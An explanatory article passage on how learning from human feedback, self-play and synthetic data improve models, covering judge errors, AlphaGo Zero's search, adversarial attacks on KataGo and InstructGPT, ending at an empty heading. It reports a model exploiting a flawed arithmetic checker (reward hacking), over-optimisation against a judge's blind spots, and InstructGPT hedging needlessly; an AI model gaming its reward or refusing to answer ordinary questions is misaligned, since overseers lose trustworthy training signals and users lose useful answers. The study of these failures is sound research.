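# Learning from human feedback, self-play and synthetic data: where each method's improvement comes from

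## Tasks, attempts and judgement: the parts of a training signal

Learning from human feedback, self-play and synthetic data are three ways of training an AI model beyond having it copy what people have written or done. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In self-play, a model supplies its own opponent or its own tasks. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. The methods overlap, and developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often use more than one to build a single model.

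A model that trains on its own games or its own text needs another source of information to learn anything new, such as the rules of a game, a person's opinion or a program that checks answers. How far each method can improve the model depends heavily on what that source is and how often it is wrong.

### Imitation and reinforcement

A language model's training starts with pretraining. The developer takes a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in the text. The resulting "base model" has learned to imitate human writing, so it continues a prompt without necessarily answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama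 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next word, but only on good answers to questions, so it remains imitation. The model learns from these examples what to write, but not which of its own answers are bad.

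Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle: nobody tells the child the correct angle for the handlebars, but falling off is informative. The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible move or answer. The policy makes an attempt, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and training changes the parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the most common family of methods, policy gradients, the update has the form

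change in parameters ∝ (how good the attempt was) × (the direction that makes the attempt more likely)

A positive first factor makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. "How good" usually means how much better than average. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model gets a problem right in one of four attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all four attempts fail, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

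### How far the policy has moved

Trainers rarely maximize reward alone, because the policy could lose many of the base model's useful abilities. They track how far the policy has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the starting policy.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The starting policy gives each 50%, and after training the new policy gives A 90% and B 10%. For each answer, multiply the new probability by the logarithm of new over old, then add up:

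0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

An unchanged policy would give 0. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that people in the field call it one. It grows quickly when the new policy often chooses something the old one almost never chose. If the starting policy had given A only 1%, moving to 90% would give a divergence of about 3.8.

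Most training from human feedback subtracts the KL divergence, times some weight, from the reward. If A earns 1, B earns 0 and the weight is 1, moving to 90% gives 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, hardly better than the 0.50 for staying at 50%. The best policy under this penalty gives A about 73%. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/weight) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.9%.

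### Judges, and three questions

The judge is whatever scores an attempt: the rules of a game, a person, a program or another model. A verifier is a judge that checks correctness by program, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for computer code. (Many researchers use "verifier" for model judges as well.)

Judges, including verifiers, make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. When rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject about 7 to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting or notation. Language models are more prone to accepting wrong answers. On one standard set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, and some model judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon.

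Training methods differ in who or what supplies the tasks, makes the attempts and judges them. In pretraining, human writers supplied both the opening of each text and its continuation, and the only judging was the choice of which texts to keep. In instruction fine-tuning, the attempts still come from outside the model being trained, though now often from another model. For example, most of Tülu 3's roughly one million fine-tuning examples were synthetic. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself makes the attempts. This has the advantage of including the model's own mistakes in the training data, but someone or something has to recognise them as mistakes.

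### What a filter can and cannot do

A simple calculation shows how much the training signal depends on the judge. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 10% of the time, and the judge accepts all of those answers. The other 90% of its answers are wrong, and the judge rejects most of them but mistakenly accepts some, equal to 5% of all answers.

In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the best ones, here those the judge passes. This is close to reinforcement learning. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers approximates a policy-gradient update, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this procedure as reward-weighted fine-tuning that discards the failures.

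Out of 100 answers, 15 pass, and 10 of those are right. A model that imitates the passed answers perfectly will be right 10/15 of the time, or 67%, up from 10%. Another round of filtering with the same judge won't improve it further, because the third of its answers that are still wrong all contain errors the judge misses, so the judge passes everything. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) give the equivalent rule in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* for a model that keeps trying until a judge accepts an answer. With unlimited tries, the share of right answers converges to the judge's precision, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are right.

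An exact judge would pass only the 10 right answers, and the limit would be 100%. With no judge at all, the model imitates everything it wrote and the expected share stays at 10%. (In practice a finite sample also loses some rare answers each time, which over many rounds leads to model collapse.)

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
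| Misses the same errors every time | 10% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Misses errors equally often, but at random | 10% | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Exact | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judge with random errors accepts 5 wrong answers in 90, as many as the judge with a fixed blind spot. But the wrong answers it accepts are ordinary ones, which it will probably reject next time. So more rounds help against random errors but not against a blind spot.

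Experiments support this fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short Python problems with a corrupted judge. Each time the model produced a group of attempts, there was a fixed probability that all of the group's test results would be reversed together. At 20% corruption the model ended within about 1 point of a clean run, and at 30% within about 2, though the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Performance fell substantially at 40%. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so at 30% corruption the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its normal strength, which is weak but still in the right direction. Not every model is this robust. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.

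Errors that the model can trigger at will do far more damage. In one controlled test in the survey, researchers gave a checker for arithmetic problems a flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the keyword "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a flaw gave the reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Whether the model can reliably trigger a judge's errors therefore matters more than how often the judge is wrong at first. The judge in the 10/85/5 example is initially wrong about only 5% of the answers it sees, but it can do more harm than the 20% corruption that had little effect on Qwen3 8B.

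In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the ceiling for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data. If a model repeatedly generates data, filters it through a judge and retrains, its estimate drifts to the centre of the judge's beliefs. The early gains can be large, but unless that centre is the truth, they level off and may reverse. They also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its output looked comparable to that of a generator trained on all 60,000 digits in the collection. Without the filter, quality deteriorated badly.

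The value of a judge depends on the model as well. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the formula. If the model is right with probability a, and the judge passes a wrong answer with probability e, then the share of passed answers that are wrong is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

With e at 5/90, as in the example, about 5% of the filtered set is wrong if the model is right 50% of the time, one-third if it is right 10% of the time, and 85% if it is right 1% of the time. So a filter helps least where the model is weakest, which is where a developer would most like it to work.

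### When the missed errors score higher

So far, every answer that passed has counted the same. But many judges give graded scores, and a confident wrong answer may score higher than a dull right one. Suppose the judge gives 0 to a wrong answer it catches, 1 to a right answer and 1.2 to a wrong answer it misses.

At first, reinforcement learning helps. The average reward starts at 0.16, so right answers are far above average and become more common. But the missed errors become more common faster. Once the caught errors have mostly gone, the average reward is above 1, a right answer is worse than average, and every further update makes right answers rarer. Under the rule for the KL penalty, the best policy is right 21% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, 44% with 0.25, 21% with 0.1, and under 4% with 0.05, which is worse than before training. The reward rises with each reduction in the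 weight. This is a small example of over-optimisation, and it explains why trainers use the KL penalty.

### What the example leaves out

The example's biggest omission is generalisation. A real model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one set of problems changes its behaviour on others, for better or worse. The example instead treats a model as a fixed set of answers whose proportions training can adjust. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow directions through city streets given as "north" or "east", then tested it with "left" and "right". Before training, it chose the correct step 80.8% of the time on the test. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3% because the model had memorised a mapping from phrases to compass points. A card game in the same study produced results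 in the same direction. Gaps this wide are probably unusual, but the 10/85/5 arithmetic could not predict any gap.

The example also holds the judge's skill constant. Better models tend to make more plausible mistakes, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a model judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers as training improves the generator.

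A model that is right 10% of the time might have a 10% chance on every question, or it might always solve one question in ten and never solve the others. In the first case, 30 attempts at a question will produce at least one right answer about 96% of the time, so a good filter will have right answers to select for nearly every question. In the second case, extra attempts don't help. Even training with an exact judge would leave its accuracy at 10%, unless practice on the solved questions also improved the model on the others.

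## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: improvement from search and the rules of the game

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without data from human games. By looking ahead, it could find better moves than its neural network's first choice, whereas a filter can only select from the answers a model already gives. DeepMind trained the network to choose these better moves without looking ahead, had the program look ahead again using the improved network, and repeated this for days.

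In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes move 37 of the second game, which astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

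### How the search works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and outputs (p, v). The policy p gives a probability for every possible move, and v is a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue. The "tree" is the branching set of positions explored so far. For each move in it, the program stores the probability P that the network gave the move, the number of times N that the search has tried it, and the average value Q of the positions it led to. One simulation goes like this:

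1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, does the same for the opponent's reply, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position, which gives a value v and a probability for each possible next move.
3. The program adds 1 to N for every move on the path and averages v into each Q, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

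The term U makes the search try moves it knows little about:

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. U is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often. The search therefore mostly follows the network's preferences at first and the results later.

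After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. In the simplest setting, a move that received 30% of the visits gets a probability of 30%. AlphaGo Zero used this setting for the first 30 moves of each training game to get a variety of positions. After that, it played the most-visited move.

### A small example

Suppose a player has two possible moves. The network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. It values the position after A at +0.3, but the opponent has a strong reply, and with that reply on the board the network's value drops to −0.6. The positions after B are all worth +0.2. With c = 1, the first six simulations are:

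| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Value returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (higher P breaks the tie) | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.33 | A | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.35 | B | +0.2 |

After 20 simulations, A has 5 visits and B has 15. The network had assigned probabilities of 80% to A and 20% to B, but B received 75% of the visits in the search. If the values stayed the same, 1,600 simulations would give B 97.5% of the visits.

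In a sense, the network already contained the information needed to reject A, because it valued the position after the strong reply correctly. Its evaluation one move earlier didn't account for that reply. If its value for the later position had also been wrong, the search would still have favored A.

Training then moves the network's outputs towards what the search and the game produced. For each position, the program stores π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The network's parameters, θ, change so as to reduce

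(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.3 and the player won, it is 0.49; if the player lost, it is 1.69. The second term is smallest when p equals π. With π at 25% for A and 75% for B, it is 1.26 for the network's original 80–20 preference and would fall to 0.56 if the network learned the new preference exactly. The last term discourages large parameters, which reduces overfitting. (This c is a different constant, which DeepMind set to 0.0001.)

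Next time, the network will favour B before any search, and the search can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after B. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes search as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes a policy and usually returns a better one. The program repeats this step, with each new network guiding the next search.

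This could be circular if v were never checked against anything outside the network. v is noise at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But every game ends, and the rules determine who won. The network can learn fairly quickly to recognise a won position near the end of a game, which makes v more useful for positions a few moves earlier. Improvement probably spreads backwards through the game in this way, although the search also reaches some finished games directly.

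Search also gives a much more detailed signal than the game's result alone. Under the policy-gradient rule from the previous section, a win would make all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. In the introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AlphaGo's search avoids this problem by suggesting a better action at every move. Search does give each position its own target, although Patel's claim that the suggested action is "strictly better" is too strong.

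### What self-play achieved

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the 2016 match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0.

That score came partly from AlphaGo Zero's better network, not only from self-play. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same set of games, the new design scored roughly 1,200 Elo points higher. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

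A cleaner comparison trained two networks of the same design, one through self-play and the other to predict the moves in a large collection of human games from an online server. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-trained player was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, matching 54.3% of them against 49.0% for the self-trained network. It had learned to reproduce human moves, including mistakes, whereas the training target in self-play improved as the player did.

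AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later replaced some of them with variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

The comparison shows that human games were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence on whether they do lasting harm to a program that starts with them and then trains by self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master was trained this way and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training and 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the margin can't be attributed to human data alone.

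The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. When DeepMind switched the search off and played the network's most probable move, the rating was 3,055. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, but nobody measured this directly, and Elo is unreliable over such large gaps. The raw network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength therefore depended on both the network and the search.

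The gap also suggests that the network could still have learned better moves from the search. After 40 days of training, the search still improved greatly on the network's first choice, though a network of that size may not have been able to learn much more. Part of the gap arose because the raw player used only p and ignored v.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against leading programs of the time. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to choose which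 ones to examine.

### Why a copy makes a good opponent

A beginner who plays only world champions loses every game and, as in the earlier case of four failed attempts at one problem, has no differing results to compare. A learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time. The result of an even game carries 1 bit of information on average, while the result of a game the learner has a 1% chance of winning carries about 0.08 bits.

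The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games get harder without anyone designing harder ones. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero mostly tried to capture stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 70 hours, its games involved several battles at once, and one was won by half a point.

DeepMind didn't test this explanation separately, but a later project began without an evenly matched opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network from random parameters to beat KataGo, a much stronger program. The network would have lost almost every game at first, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Self-play produces a schedule like this automatically.

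Self-play can leave gaps in what the program learns because its opponent is a copy of itself and tends to play the same kinds of moves. DeepMind added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program would sometimes consider moves with very low probabilities. But noise on single moves is unlikely to produce a long plan that neither side has any reason to try.

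### What the method needs

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human data because of some unusual features of Go. The program had a perfect copy of the rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, list the legal moves and score finished games. The scoring had to be exact, but human players often stop while stones that both sides know to be lost are still on the board, and agree on who owns what. DeepMind therefore trained the program under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a version that a computer can apply to any final position.

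Simulation also had to be fast. If the training games averaged 200 moves, the three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations. Each took a tiny fraction of a second, and a bad move did no harm. A method that needed a laboratory experiment or a person's opinion for each simulation could not run on this scale.

Every game of Go has a clear winner and loser, so a program that improves its chances of winning is getting better at the task itself. Conversation has no rules that determine the other person's reply or who did well. Formal mathematics is closer to Go because a program can check a proof, and DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to it in AlphaProof. Some language models now write their own tasks, but they still need something to judge the answers.

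### Beating KataGo with bad Go

These conditions gave AlphaGo Zero an exact judge. In the 10/85/5 example, an exact judge was enough to bring the model to 100%. It may not be enough in practice. In Go, the rules determine the result of every finished game correctly, but they can be applied only to the games that the program plays.

KataGo is an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far above human level. Wang and colleagues trained attackers specifically to beat it. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's parameters.

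The first attacker exploited a scoring loophole. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Human players would have given KataGo the territory, but under the literal Tromp–Taylor rules it didn't count because of the stray stones. The attack worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search.

After the researchers blocked that trick, a new attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's network often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. With 4,096 visits (simulations) a move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. With 10 million visits a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still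 lost 72% of 50 games.

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker was still weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

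More search makes the attack less effective, but only gradually. In the small example above, search corrected the network because the network valued the later position correctly. KataGo's network misvalues positions with rings of stones, so the search keeps averaging in the same kind of error until it gets very close to the capture. This resembles the judge with a fixed blind spot, except that the error is in the network's v and not in the rules.

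KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions that contained such rings. The new networks soon resisted the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences to find one that would last, training new attackers against each. The first used networks from Wu's continuing effort, which by then used more of the ring positions. The second was a KataGo network trained through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly.

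| KataGo version or defence | Visits a move | Games won by the best ring attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2024 network, more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers and search budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but the defences made attacks harder. For example, one fresh attacker beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, a determined attacker could beat every defended network, and the new rings differed from the old ones in ways that people find unimportant.

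Another attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 KataGo network at 512 visits without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally have recaptured one stone, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions may never expose a shared mistake. This seems plausible, since several programs trained this way have the weakness, but it is still a hypothesis. Nobody has shown that a different training method produces a program as strong as KataGo without the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more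 varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with much less computing power, since the attackers in the nine-round experiment needed 18 times as much as the defender.

The claim of superhuman strength is well supported in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* values that head start at about 18 points and quotes Shin saying humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the gap may be smaller than people assumed.

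It is less clear how the latest networks would do against a new attacker. KataGo's self-play run has produced over 95 million games, and in 2026 the project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that these misread complicated fights less often. But the most recent published attacks appear to be on the May 2024 network, and the earlier vision transformer was vulnerable too. KataGo's rising ratings don't measure resistance to a new attacker because, according to its training site, they come only from games against other KataGo networks, which are unlikely to try the ring attack.

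## InstructGPT: improvement from human comparisons

People can often recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer, but nobody has written rules that define either as exactly as the rules of Go define a win. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a practical way to turn these judgements into a reward.

One of their experiments taught backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot's policy trained to score well with the reward model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. (The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but contractors made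 most of those in their tests on standard tasks.)

The policy made its own attempts, as in AlphaGo Zero, so nobody had to show Hopper how to move its joints, which would have been very difficult. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest.

People's judgements sometimes worked better than a game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, a car earns points by passing other cars, which rarely happens when an untrained policy drives at random. Contractors favoured any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their judgements beat one trained on the score with a standard algorithm. In Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

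The comparisons also had to continue during training. In a test that used the game's score to simulate a human judge, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, before the policy's behavior had changed. One policy for the table-tennis game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies were very long.

People can also judge writing that they couldn't have produced. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models, argues that a model learning from demonstrations is limited by the skill of the best human writers, while people can still usefully compare two answers that are better than their own. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides some evidence. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the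 dataset. But Reddit users wrote those summaries for their own posts, so the model may not have beaten skilled writers.

### The three stages

OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, then applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. It started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters in its largest version, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process. About 40 contractors provided the human data. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and contractors wrote others. Training had three stages:

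1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers in this stage.

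A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. To learn from a pair, the reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 95% if A scores 3 higher than B. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where 1 unit of reward is about 174 Elo points.

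The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice. In the 73% example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Choosing B also changes the scores nearly three times as much, because the reward model assigned it a probability of only 27%. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so OpenAI could shift all the scores by the same amount to make the contractors' own demonstrations average 0.

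In the third stage, training raises the value of

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

Here x is a prompt, π is the policy, y is its answer and π₀ is the model from the first stage. The first term is the reward model's score. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL penalty. If an answer is ten times more likely under π than under π₀, for example, this term subtracts 2.3β from the score.

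The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because models trained without it got worse at several standard benchmarks. Raising β without adding this term lowered the reward substantially and did not fully restore the scores on two reading benchmarks.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

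GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. When OpenAI put a few examples of good behaviour before each of GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so the examples closed about half of the gap without any training. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons against the first-stage model, which had learned only from demonstrations, so the human rankings seem to have contributed a large part of the improvement.

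The two fine-tuning runs for the largest model together used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks and French-to-English translation, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The pretraining term reduced these losses, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading benchmarks. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI suspected that it hedged partly because contractors had been told to reward humility about uncertain claims.

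### Selecting abilities or adding them

A model with 1.3 billion parameters almost certainly knows less than one with 175 billion, so contractors who preferred the smaller one were probably rewarding it for doing what the prompt asked. This fits the view that human feedback mainly selects among abilities that a model gained in pretraining. *LIMA* (2023) proposed a strong version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, which was enough to make it follow instructions well.

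Exam results are consistent with this. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports an average score on multiple-choice questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Scores on some individual exams changed more, in both directions. The score on the mathematical part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on the mathematical part of the SAT, an exam for college applicants, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of these changes may be noise, since each exam has few questions.

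InstructGPT's rankings also contained little information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, and 33,000 rankings carry at most about 76 kilobytes. This is far too little to teach a model French from nothing. But a small signal can still lead to new abilities if the learner makes enough attempts. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go given only the rules, which would fit in a few kilobytes.

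The answers the policy tries therefore matter, and the KL penalty restricts them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the first section's rule for the best policy under the penalty. A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start. With β at 0.1, an answer that is 50 times rarer needs a reward advantage of 0.39. An answer that is a trillion times rarer needs 2.8, but in practice the policy would never produce it, so the reward model would never score it. Li and Liu conclude that training which stays close to the base model mostly makes its existing behaviours more or less frequent.

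The backflip shows that this limit doesn't come from human comparisons themselves. Hopper's policy began untrained, no penalty kept it close to a starting policy, and simulated attempts were easy to run in large numbers. People also compared new behaviours as they appeared. Under these conditions, comparisons produced an ability that the policy clearly didn't have before.

The best evidence that later training adds abilities to language models comes from data other than human comparisons. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, but reasoning on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. The models could also learn and use facts from after the end of their pretraining data. Human comparisons might not have the same effect, because a ranking contains much less information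 than a written example. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly found that superficial changes could account for improvements in safety and reductions in toxic language, but not for all of the improvement in mathematics and truthfulness.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "have" an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score, including any extra data or parameters the program supplies to the model. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But base models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had been through later training needed far shorter ones.

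This partly supports both sides. Pretraining made the high scores possible, but an ability that takes a gigabyte to bring out is of little use to someone typing a question. For comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters usually takes up only about 14 gigabytes.

Selection probably explains most of InstructGPT's improvement, since the method used a strong base model, a KL penalty and little human data, and a prompt alone could produce much of the gain. Selection also makes answers less varied, because the policy concentrates on the ones people like. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this loss of diversity as a common result of RLHF and tries to reduce it with an extra reward for novelty.

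### The limits of human judges

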